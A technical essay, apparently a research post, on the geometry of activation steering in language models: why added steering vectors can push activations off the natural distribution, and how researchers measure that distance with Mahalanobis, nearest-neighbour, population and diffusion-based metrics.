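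Call the mean activation on texts lacking the trait $\mu_A$ and the mean on texts showing it $\mu_B$, so that $v = \mu_B - \mu_A$. Suppose an operator adds the whole of $v$, with a coefficient of 1, to every activation $h$ from the texts lacking the trait. Then

$$\text{mean}(h+v) = \mu_A + (\mu_B - \mu_A) = \mu_B, \qquad (h+v)-\mu_B = h-\mu_A$$

The average activation moves exactly to the target mean. Each activation keeps its offset from the average, so the cloud of activations keeps its size and shape. Its covariance, which measures how much the activations vary along each direction and which directions vary together, also stays the same.

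Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Representation Surgery* that plain addition has the smallest average squared change among all maps that match the means by multiplying the activation by a matrix and then adding a fixed vector. To match the means, the average movement has to be $v$, and the average squared movement can never be less than the squared length of the average movement. Addition reaches this minimum because it moves every activation by exactly $v$.

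If the two clouds have the same shape, the shifted one coincides with the target and steering produces perfectly natural activations. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes this using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving points as little as possible overall. For two bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds with equal covariance, the optimal map is a pure shift. If their covariances differ, the map also has to stretch or squeeze the source cloud. Suppose that along some direction the source activations have a standard deviation of 4 and the target activations have one of 1. An activation two standard deviations above the source mean is 8 units above it, so after addition it is eight standard deviations above the target mean. The optimal map would also shrink this offset to 2 units.

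Steering matches the means only when the coefficient is 1, $v$ keeps its original length, and the activations resemble those from the source texts. At a coefficient of 3, the average overshoots the target by twice the original gap. Smaller coefficients aren't necessarily safer. If the two means are ten standard deviations apart along $v$, a coefficient of 0.5 leaves the average activation five standard deviations from both. Whether that is unnatural depends on whether other texts, such as mildly angry ones, produce activations in between.

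Singh's group found signs that real clouds differ in shape. They shifted the activations of men's biographies toward those of women's and checked whether each biography's nearest neighbours still shared its gender. Matching the covariance as well as the mean mixed the groups better than matching the mean alone. With both matched, about 52% of the 128 nearest neighbours shared a biography's gender, which is what chance predicts. Matching the covariance would have made no difference if the clouds had already had the same shape.

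But matching the target more closely didn't preserve fluency. When Singh and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text, matching the means cut the share of toxic completions from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariance too cut it to 9%. The perplexity of the output under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with the means matched, and to 30.7 with the covariance matched too. The covariance match also steered more strongly, which may explain the further rise in perplexity. They applied both methods at the last hidden layer, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about how later layers handle unfamiliar input.

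### Unequal variance

A steering step of 10 units is ordinary along a direction where activations have a standard deviation of 20, because it covers half a standard deviation. Along a direction where the standard deviation is 2, the same step covers five standard deviations, which is extreme. The steered activation can have the same length in both cases.

Most steering vectors combine both kinds of direction. Suppose $v$ goes 18 units along the wide direction and 6 along the narrow one. The narrow part makes up only 10% of the vector's squared length, but it moves the activation by three standard deviations, while the wide part moves it by 0.9. Mahalanobis distance is measured in standard deviations, so the narrow part accounts for 92% of the squared distance. A small unintended difference between the two sets of texts can therefore cause most of the departure if it lies along a direction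 in which activations vary little.

Some evidence suggests that this scaling matters for behaviour. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters about 2,000 personas, such as a conflict-averse paediatrician. They averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions and subtracted the activations the model produced without a persona. They then tested whether distances between the resulting vectors predicted which personas behave alike. Each test compared a reference persona with one that behaved similarly and one that behaved differently, judged by their answers to separate questions about everyday situations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the similar persona was closer to the reference in 62.1% of tests by ordinary distance and 64.3% by variance-scaled distance, where chance is 50%. The gain is small but appeared in all three models. The personas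 came from prompts rather than steering, so the result doesn't show that a large variance-scaled step damages the text.

### Features that don't occur together

Every feature in an activation can have a normal value even when the combination of values is impossible. Ignoring texts that mix languages, suppose a model has separate directions for English, French and German, and every text activates exactly one of them at strength 1. Subtracting the English mean from the French mean gives a vector that removes one unit of English and adds one unit of French.

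| Text being steered | Coefficient | English | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| English | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| English | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| German | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row looks like natural text. The vector works there because it removes English as it adds French, but when the text is German, it removes English that wasn't present and leaves the German in place. If the operator had compared French text with computer code, the vector would add French and remove none of the three languages. English text would then end up with one unit of English and one of French, which are each normal values but never occur together.

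*PersonaManifold* cites earlier reports that personality traits are not independent in activation space, and that adding several trait vectors can produce behaviour far from the intended mix.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a way to test how much the combination of features matters. It builds artificial activations for GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One version picks features at random. Another also accounts for how often each feature is normally active, and a third reproduces geometric relations found among the features of real activations. The test compares the model's response to each version with its response to real activations. If any sum of real features were natural enough, the random version should produce responses as close to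 the real ones as the other versions do.

Dependence also matters when a trait takes different forms in different contexts. Abdullaev and colleagues argue that activations for a concept often form clusters, so a single vector can't steer them all equally well. Suppose one cluster of source activations needs to move up by 4 units and an equally large one by 8. The difference of means moves both by 6, which is right on average but overshoots the first cluster's target by 2 and falls short of the second's by 2.

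In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) found this kind of disagreement in data on corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They grouped the activations for uncorrigible answers into clusters and computed a separate steering vector for each. These vectors pointed in substantially different directions from the single vector computed from the whole set.

### Curvature and the days of the week

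On a curve, the right steering direction changes from point to point. For example, the seven weekdays could be evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees and each later day 51.4 degrees further around. Monday is then at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), so the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78).

Adding it to Monday gives Tuesday exactly. Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the same vector to it gives

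$$(-0.90,\ 0.43) + (-0.38,\ 0.78) = (-1.28,\ 1.22)$$

This point has a radius of 1.76 and an angle of about 136 degrees, which puts it far outside the circle and between Wednesday and Thursday. The step meant to reach Friday has therefore moved back toward Wednesday. The correct vector from Thursday to Friday points in almost the opposite direction to that step.

| Starting day | Intended day | Radius after addition | Angle | Nearest day by angle |
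|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 1.00 | 51° | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 1.58 | 81° | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 1.86 | 109° | Wednesday |
| Thursday | Friday | 1.76 | 136° | Thursday |
| Friday | Saturday | 1.32 | 165° | Thursday |
| Saturday | Sunday | 0.63 | 198° | Friday |
| Sunday | Monday | 0.25 | 0° | Monday |

Only Monday ends up on the circle. Using a difference of means over the whole week doesn't help. Every day appears once as a starting day and once as an intended day, so both means are at the centre and the vector for "one day later" is zero. Adding it leaves every activation unchanged, even though the means match perfectly.

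Normalisation wouldn't correct the circle's radius either. It rescales the whole activation, but a circle like this lies in only a few of the activation's directions, so the weekday part stays too large or too small relative to the rest.

### Straight and curved paths through real activations

Language models arrange weekdays in a ring. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether steering along such a shape gives more natural output than steering straight across it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the residual stream at layer 28 on the last token of each prompt and averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer. After reducing the activations to their 64 main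 components of variation, they fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve formed a closed loop for weekdays and months and stayed open for letters and ages.

They also fitted a curve through the model's natural output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and above 0.99 for ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less strongly with the output distances, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 for ages.

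To steer, the group chose two answers and moved the activation from one average to the other in 50 steps, along either the curve or a straight line. At each step they compared the steered output probabilities $p$ with the closest point $q$ on the natural output curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$D(p,q) = -\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}$$

The distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the steered model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Thursday, and the nearest natural output puts all of its probability on Monday, the distance is about 0.35. The score for a path is the sum of the distances at its 50 steps, so a lower score means a more natural path.

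Straight paths scored 2.6 to 3 times as high as curved ones. Along a curved path, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along a straight path, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Even so, the straight weekday paths averaged only about 0.019 per step, which is a small departure, though the departure midway could be larger than this average.

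The straight and curved paths also differed in how much of the prompt's activation they kept. For straight paths, the group replaced the entire activation with a point between two averages, which erased whatever was specific to the prompt. For curved paths, they replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest. This extra loss could explain some of the straight paths' disadvantage.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the same four tasks with both paths limited to the same 64 components, and the difference nearly disappeared.

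| Concepts | Different edits, straight | Different edits, curved | Both 64 components, straight | Both 64 components, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 |

The two studies used different versions of the model, so the sizes of their scores can't be compared, but straight and curved paths can still be compared within each study. The tie also has a weakness, because these edits often failed to steer the model. At the end of the path, the target was the model's top answer for only 29% of weekday pairs and 42% of letter pairs, and two paths that barely change the output will score alike. But for months and ages, the target was the top answer every time, and the scores were still close.

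Oozeer and colleagues also trained a network to find paths through the full activation space, guided by differences between the model's outputs. These paths scored 0.0085 on weekdays and 0.046 on months, much better than either 64-component path. They did worse on letters and much worse on ages, where they scored 0.531. This method replaces the whole activation, as Wurgaft and colleagues did on their straight paths, so replacing it doesn't by itself have to make weekday outputs unnatural. That makes curvature a more likely reason for the poor straight-line results on weekdays and months. However, the comparison lacks a control that follows a straight path through the full space in the same model.

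Wurgaft's group also has evidence that doesn't depend on comparing the two edits. They chose a sequence of natural outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays and 0.47 against 0.24 for ages. I find this more convincing than the original comparison because the search didn't reward staying near the activation curve.

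### How much does curvature matter beyond ordered lists?

Whether a straight step leaves a curved surface depends on how long the step is relative to the curve. On a sphere of radius $r$, a step of length $\alpha$ at right angles to the radius ends at a distance of

$$\sqrt{r^2+\alpha^2}-r \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2r}$$

from the surface, where the approximation holds for short steps. Doubling a short step therefore roughly quadruples the departure. This would fit the familiar pattern in which small coefficients do little harm and larger ones quickly become destructive, although other explanations fit it too.

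Raval's group tested the effect of curvature with artificial data. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere of radius $10/\kappa$ in a 512-dimensional space and varied the curvature setting $\kappa$ from 0.1 to 20. They compared ordinary addition with their own method, which uses a nonlinear change of coordinates to turn a straight step into a curved one. The methods performed similarly when $\kappa$ was below 2. Addition pushed points far from the data when $\kappa$ was above about 8, and the curved method kept them about three times closer to the data than addition did when $\kappa$ was above 10.

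The test demonstrates the geometry clearly, but its design partly determines the result because it used steering strengths up to 20 at every curvature. At the lowest curvature, the sphere's radius is 100, so the longest step at right angles to the radius ends about 2 units from the surface. At the highest, the radius is 0.5, so the same step is forty times the radius and ends 19.5 units from the surface. The experiment also didn't include a language model, so it can't show how leaving the surface affects text.

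To find out how curved real activations are, Raval and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, which compress each activation into a shorter code and then reconstruct it. For concepts such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking, they divided the shortest curved distance between two activations by the straight distance between their codes, and took ratios other than 1 as evidence against a flat space. But the ratio also depends on how much the network stretches the codes when it reconstructs activations, because stretching changes only the curved distance. If reconstruction tripled every length, a perfectly flat space would have a ratio of 3.

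*PersonaManifold* reports a similar ratio for its personas. It links each persona to its nearest neighbours and takes the shortest route through these links as the curved distance. For random pairs, the ratio of curved to straight distance was most often between 1.15 and 1.25. About 60% of pairs were above 1.2, and the top quarter were above 1.5. On the weekday circle, the ratio is 1.03 for neighbouring days and 1.38 for days three apart, so 1.5 would imply a strongly bent path. Here too, factors other than curvature affect the ratio. Each link's length depends on the local variance, so unequal variance can change the ratio without any curvature, and a route that must pass through sampled personas will zigzag somewhat even in a flat space.

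Xu and colleagues then steered between personas along both kinds of path, and three people rated how natural the resulting dialogues were, from 1 to 5. For pairs in the top quarter by ratio, curved paths averaged 3.91 and straight ones 3.18. For pairs in the bottom quarter, the averages were 3.72 and 3.65. Those two scores were almost bound to be close, because the paths nearly coincide there and both methods add nearly the same vectors. The drop in the straight paths' scores from nearly flat pairs to strongly bent ones is more informative, because the curved paths showed no such drop. We would expect this pattern if cutting across the bend made the dialogues less natural. The ratings also cover whole dialogues rather than single-word answers.

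### From two known points to one added vector

Most of this evidence concerns paths between two known points. Both ends are averages of natural activations, so any problem should appear in between. Someone who adds a rudeness vector knows only that the starting point is natural. Following a path between known points and adding a vector can also produce opposite errors, and a model could work normally after one but not the other. On a weekday circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday is inside the circle, at a radius of 0.22, while adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point outside it, at 1.76.

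A broad trait may not have a curve to follow, either. The usual steering vector comes from two group means, and the smoothest curve through two points is a straight line. The method from *Manifold Steering* would therefore give the same path as linear steering if applied to those means alone. To detect curvature, researchers would need intermediate groups in a known order, such as texts at several levels of rudeness. Weekdays and ages already have such an order. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, sycophancy and persuasion among the concepts they haven't tested, and note that their tasks measure only the next token.

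The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. Only about three layers remain after layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, so there is little later computation to disrupt. An activation halfway between Monday and Thursday might produce a strange mixture of days because the remaining layers decode that mixture correctly. The output would then be unnatural even though every layer still worked reliably.

The persona experiment is closer to ordinary steering because it adds a persona vector to a running model's activation. But its curve runs through averaged persona vectors, while the later layers receive the sum of the added vector and the current activation. The added vector can therefore resemble a known persona's even when the sum is unlike anything the model produces naturally.

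Raval's group tested broad traits directly, with mixed results. On multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking, the curved method changed the models' answers more than addition in seven of eight comparisons. On open-ended writing, addition produced more of the trait in four of eight cases, the curved method in three, and they tied in one. For rudeness, addition raised the trait score by 85.7 points out of 100 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, against 26.1 for the curved method, while in Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct the curved method led by 100 to 61. These scores measure only how strongly the trait came through, so they don't show whether following a curve keeps the writing coherent.

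## How distance from natural activations is measured

To test whether leaving the natural distribution ruins text, researchers need to measure how far a steered activation lies from natural ones. They use several measures that often disagree, so the same step can be ordinary by one and extreme by another. Some measures can reflect only the length of the added vector.

### Early plots

Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) illustrated the problem with plots in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, before most researchers tried to measure it. They ran toxic and non-toxic sentences through a language model, averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens, and plotted single coordinates (individual numbers in the activation vector). Each plot had three curves, showing the coordinate's values on toxic sentences, on non-toxic sentences, and on toxic sentences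 after steering.

For a constant shift, they used a vector derived from a classifier, with a coefficient of 8. It moved some coordinates slightly and others a long way, so the steered curve often overlapped poorly with the non-toxic one. A constant shift moves a curve without changing its width, but they found that activations for toxic and non-toxic sentences often have different spreads in Gemma 2 2B. Their own method also rescales each coordinate, and its curves matched the non-toxic ones much better.

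The plots show that a constant shift can miss its target. They don't show how common this is, because the group picked the coordinate in each layer that best separated the two kinds of sentence. Each plot also shows only one coordinate, so a steered activation could fall within the natural range in every plot and still combine values that never occur together naturally.

### Length and position along the steering direction

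The simplest measure is the norm ratio, which is an activation's length after steering divided by its length before. It doesn't measure direction. Shuffling the order of an activation's numbers gives a norm ratio of exactly 1 and keeps their average and spread, but the result is probably unlike anything the model produces. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) uses shuffled activations as one of its artificial comparisons.

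The standardised projection measures position along the steering direction $s$, which has length one:

$$z = \frac{h'\cdot s - m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $h\cdot s$ over the reference activations. If $\sigma$ is 4, adding $20s$ raises $z$ by 5.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tracks this score relative to texts that show the trait, using the first 50 tokens of each answer so that differences in answer length don't distort the comparison. It also tracks the length of the change to the activation, but for plain addition at one site, that length is $\alpha$ times the length of $v$ and doesn't depend on natural activations.

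The size of $\sigma$ depends on whether researchers average over tokens first. The same study computes its standard deviations from activations averaged over whole responses. One of its steering methods then moves individual tokens to a chosen number of these standard deviations above the positive mean. The best setting for honesty in Llama-3.3-70B was 36, and the answers still scored 87 out of 100 for coherence, against 95 for the unsteered model with an honest prompt. Averages vary much less than single tokens do. If a response had 100 independent tokens, its average would have a tenth of their standard deviation, so 36 standard deviations of the average would equal 3.6 standard deviations of a single token. Real tokens aren't independent, so the true conversion is different, but a score based on averages can still greatly overstate how unusual a single token is.

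Other researchers measure position relative to the gap between the two groups of texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) puts the mean without the trait at −1 and the mean with it at 1. A coefficient of 3 then moves an average activation from −1 to 5. That position is twenty standard deviations beyond the trait texts' mean if their standard deviation on this scale is 0.2, but only two if it is 2. The paper finds that the groups overlap more for behaviours that are harder to steer, so the same position can be much less unusual for those behaviours.

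A high projection can also make an activation appear more typical of the trait than any real example. Dalili and colleagues show that several steering methods amount to raising the ratio of the density of activations with the trait to the density of activations without it. Suppose both densities are Gaussian along the steering direction, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2 with the trait and 0 without it. At position 10, the ratio is about 66 million to one, although 10 is eight standard deviations above the mean for activations with the trait. Steering can keep raising the ratio while both densities fall toward zero.

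An activation can be unnatural even when its projection onto the steering direction is modest. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.95, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Steering moves an activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0). Its projection is now two standard deviations from the mean, which is fairly ordinary. But if activations are Gaussian, the first feature has a standard deviation of only 0.31 among those whose second feature is 0, so a value of 2 is 6.4 standard deviations out.

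### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes these correlations into account. For a reference distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

When the axes are uncorrelated, this means dividing the offset along each axis by that axis's standard deviation, then taking the square root of the sum of the squares. With variances of 100 and 1, the standard deviations are 10 and 1, so a step of 10 from the mean scores 1 along the first axis and 10 along the second. A step of the same length that moves equally along both axes covers 7.07 units on each and scores 7.1, nearly all of it from the second axis. In the example with correlated features, the formula gives 6.4.

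Adding $\alpha v$ to an activation and expanding the square gives

$$d^2(h+\alpha v) = d^2(h) + 2\alpha\,(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}v + \alpha^2\,v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$$

The last term grows with $\alpha^2$ and is never negative. The middle term can have either sign, and it is negative when the vector initially moves the activation toward the reference mean. For example, if the variances are still 100 and 1, the activation starts 20 units below the mean on the wide axis, and $v$ is (10, 1), then the squared distance is $4 - 4\alpha + 2\alpha^2$.

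| Coefficient | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 100 | 10.0 |

A coefficient of 1 makes this activation more typical, and 2 returns it to its original distance. Above 2, the squared term outweighs the linear term, so the activation ends up farther away than it started. Vogels and colleagues solve this quadratic equation at each token to find the largest coefficient that stays within a chosen distance.

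At large coefficients, the Mahalanobis distance is close to $\alpha\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}$ regardless of the starting activation, so for a fixed vector and site it is roughly proportional to the coefficient $\alpha$. An experiment that only increases the coefficient of one vector at one site therefore can't show that Mahalanobis distance predicts damage any better than the coefficient does. Testing that requires vectors or sites where the same coefficient produces different distances.

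### How extra dimensions hide a shift

Suppose activations have 100 independent Gaussian dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1. A natural activation's squared distance from the mean is a sum of 100 squared deviations that average 1 each, so it averages 100. Its standard deviation is about 14, and its 95th percentile is about 124.

Steering then adds three standard deviations in one direction. An activation's value $z$ in that direction becomes $z+3$, and its square rises by $6z+9$, which averages 9. The average squared distance therefore goes from 100 to 109, well below 124, the 95th percentile for natural activations. Only about one steered activation in six exceeds that percentile, compared with one natural activation in twenty. Yet along the steering direction alone, about one natural activation in 740 lies three or more standard deviations above the mean.

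| Dimensions | Average squared distance | 95th percentile | Step needed for the steered average to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.7 standard deviations |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 124 | 4.9 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,246 | 12.2 |

Each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. If these numbers were independent and Gaussian, steering could move activations twelve standard deviations in one direction before the average activation crossed the limit.

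Comparing each activation with itself before steering removes much of this noise. In the 100-dimensional example, steering changes the squared distance by 9 on average, with a standard deviation of 6, while squared distances vary much more among unsteered activations. Averaging over many activations also reduces the noise. With 1,000 steered activations, the uncertainty in the average squared distance is only about 0.5, so a rise of 9 is easy to detect.

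### Choosing components and estimating the covariance

Another remedy is to measure distance in fewer dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them, and researchers keep the first few. Vogels and colleagues keep enough to account for 40% of the variance. In Gemma-2-2B, steering was strongest and most stable when they kept between 30% and 42% of the variance, so 40% is a reasonable setting for their method. But they chose it by how well the model followed the steering, which doesn't show how well the distance separates natural activations from unnatural ones.

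PCA also drops the directions with the least variance, where a step of a given size adds most to the distance. The earlier vector goes 18 units along a direction with a standard deviation of 20 and 6 units along one with a standard deviation of 2. Starting from the mean, its full distance is 3.1. If PCA drops the narrow direction, the distance falls to 0.9. Vogels and colleagues partly address this by running PCA on texts with and without the trait together, so that a large difference between the groups adds variance and PCA keeps its direction. PCA might still drop the direction of a weaker trait.

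*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* keeps 200 components and divides whatever lies outside them by the standard deviation of the kept component that varies least. This includes every direction but underweights those with the least variation. If that component has a standard deviation of 2 and a discarded direction has one of 0.5, a step of 3 in the discarded direction counts as 1.5 standard deviations instead of 6.

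Researchers also have to estimate the covariance from a limited number of activations. With 500 activations of 4,096 numbers each, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,597 directions, so the matrix has no inverse. Using more activations than dimensions solves that problem but still leaves a bias. If a researcher fits a 100-dimensional Gaussian to 200 activations, those activations have an average squared distance of about 100, while new activations from the same distribution average about 204. The average for new activations falls to about 111 when the Gaussian is fitted to 1,000 activations, and to about 101 with 10,000. A researcher who sets the limit using the fitting data could therefore report a large departure for steered activations even at a steering coefficient of zero. Setting the limit on separate natural activations avoids this.

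### When the distribution isn't Gaussian

Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance, which fully describe a Gaussian but can badly misdescribe other distributions. Suppose natural activations form two equal clusters along some direction, at −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0, so an activation at 0 has a distance of zero, even though it is ten standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. The centre of the weekday circle also looks typical by this measure, although the natural activations lie around the circle's edge.

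Evidence is mixed on how close real activations are to Gaussian. *RDQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, reports that the residual stream of LLaMA-3-8B fails a standard normality test at 27 of 32 layers (though it lists six passing layers rather than five), and the distribution at one layer it plots has two peaks. *Expected Attention* (2025) finds that hidden states mostly have a single peak and are roughly Gaussian, apart from a few extreme outliers. These findings are compatible, because a test with enough data will reject a distribution that is only slightly non-Gaussian. Neither finding settles how to measure distance, because points can have an ordinary-looking spread along each axis and still leave the middle empty, as points on a circle do.

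Language models respond differently to real activations and random substitutes. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* gradually moved a real activation toward another real activation or toward a random point sampled to approximate the distribution of real activations. GPT-2's output went through a sharp change sooner when the target was real. If the random points had fully matched that distribution, both kinds of target would have had the same effect, so the sampling must have missed structure that affects the model.

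*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* reports a similar difference in newer models. It tries to tell natural activations from artificial Gaussian ones by how quickly the model's state changes around each. The separation scores were 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.98 for OLMo 3 7B and 0.94 for Qwen 3 8B, where 1 is perfect. The score depends on the layer, and in Llama it fell to 0.56 at layer 31. The more closely the artificial activations matched the natural covariance, the more this result counts against Mahalanobis distance, because closely matched activations would have normal distances even though the model responds to them differently.

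### Nearest neighbours and local planes

Distance to the nearest natural activation needs no assumption about overall shape. For reference activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ it is

$$d_{\text{NN}}(x) = \min_i \|x-h_i\|$$

In the example with two clusters, the empty midpoint is far from every reference activation, so nearest-neighbour distance correctly gives it a high score. The raw distance is hard to interpret alone because it shrinks as the reference set grows. Researchers can calibrate it against the distance from each natural activation to its nearest neighbour in the rest of the set. Using the fifth or tenth nearest neighbour makes the score depend less on one stray sample.

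A rare natural activation can look unnatural if the reference set contains nothing like it. Conversely, an unnatural steered activation can look natural if the set includes the original activation. The score then can't exceed the length of the added vector, because that is the distance between the original and steered activations.

Extra dimensions hide a shift here too. In the 100-dimensional example, two unrelated natural activations are typically about 14.1 units apart. Adding a step of three standard deviations to one of them increases this distance to about 14.5, or by about 2%.

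If natural activations lie near a thin curved surface, a local plane can fill the gaps between samples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* takes the nearest neighbours of a reference activation $x_i$, finds the principal components that explain 95% of their variance, and measures how far the steered activation lies from the plane they span:

$$d_{\text{plane}}(x) = \min_i \|(I-P_i)(x-x_i)\|$$

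The matrix $P_i$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the plane at $x_i$, so $I-P_i$ leaves only the part perpendicular to the plane.

A local plane extends infinitely, so a point can have zero residual and still be far from the natural activations. On the weekday circle, the local plane at Monday is the vertical line touching the circle at (1, 0). The point (1, 5) is on that line, so its residual is zero, even though its distance from Monday is five times the circle's radius.

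Taking the minimum over every reference activation makes this worse. Any point outside a circle lies on a tangent to it, so if the reference set covers the whole circle, every outside point scores zero. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gave a point at radius 1.76, which would score zero and pass as natural. The paper's formula takes this minimum, but its wording suggests using only the plane at the nearest reference activation, which would give the same point a residual of 0.76.

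The paper also measures how well a weighted sum of nearby natural activations can reproduce the steered one. The weights must add up to 1 but can be negative, so this measure has a similar weakness. For example, with neighbours at 0 and 1, weights of −4 and 5 exactly reproduce the point 5, even though it is far from both.

The plane may not matter much in a large model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* fits it to 30 neighbours, which can span at most 29 dimensions, while an activation may have thousands. Nearly all of a random step would then lie outside the plane. This may be why the paper's plane residuals and nearest-neighbour distances performed almost identically at detecting misleading interventions.

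### Distances between whole populations

Some researchers compare a large set of steered activations with a large set of natural ones. Earth Mover's distance pairs every activation in one set with an activation in the other and finds the pairing with the smallest average distance. For two sets of $N$ activations,

$$\text{EMD} = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_i-h'_{\pi(i)}\|$$

where $\pi$ is a choice of pairing. Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the two sets. Its usual form is

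$$\text{FD} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace term is zero when the covariances match. For example, if half of one set is at −1 and half at 1, and the other set is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the Fréchet distance is zero. Earth Mover's distance is about 0.54, because it compares the full shapes.

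Earth Mover's distance and Fréchet distance don't show whether steered activations are natural if a researcher compares them with the same activations before steering. Steering adds $\alpha v$ to every activation and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the Earth Mover's distance is exactly $\alpha\|v\|$ and the Fréchet distance is exactly $\alpha^2\|v\|^2$. A shift of 10 along an axis with variance 100 therefore gets the same score as a shift of 10 along an axis with variance 1. To assess naturalness, researchers have to compare the steered activations with a separate population, such as activations from texts that already show the trait.

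*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* measures the distance between activations altered with mean-difference vectors and the natural activations they were meant to imitate, using 100 contexts and four token positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As a baseline, it measures the distance between two sets of natural activations, because finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly. The altered activations were further from the natural ones than this baseline. The paper plots layer 10, where the distance was smallest, but notes that the distance didn't always agree with how different the populations looked in the plots.

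A population score can't rate a single steered activation, which has no covariance, or show which activations moved. If steering moves all of 1,000 activations by 1 unit in the same direction, Earth Mover's distance is 1. If it moves only ten of them by 100 units in that direction, the distance is also 1, but the second case might ruin ten tokens while the first might have no noticeable effect.

A more basic problem is that neither distance measures whether an activation fits its text. If activations are swapped between texts so that none fits the words before it, the population is unchanged and both distances are zero.

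### Learning the distribution with a diffusion model

Luo and colleagues train a neural network to represent the distribution of activations without assuming it is Gaussian. They train it by mixing each real activation $z_0$ with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1-t)z_0+t\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the real activation, and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$ and predicts the difference $\epsilon-z_0$, which is the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes small steps opposite to the predicted direction.

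This can produce non-Gaussian distributions. Suppose real values form tight clusters at −10 and 10, and the network receives the mixture 4 at $t=0.5$. A real value of 10 would mean the noise was −2, which is plausible, while −10 would mean it was 18, which is practically impossible. The network should therefore predict a difference of about −12, and following that back to $t=0$ gives 4 + 6 = 10. Other starting noise leads to −10, and hardly any leads to values between the clusters.

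The group trained these models on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama-1B or Llama-8B, computed on text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The largest one for Llama-1B had 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama-1B itself.

Researchers can't judge a generated activation by looking at it, so they used several checks, including the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones, with one token taken from each document. For comparison, they also scored reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, which have an advantage because they start from real activations. The distance between two sets of real activations shows how much of the measured distance comes from sampling error.

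| Activations compared with real ones | Llama-1B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (sampling error) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Best diffusion model | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse-autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

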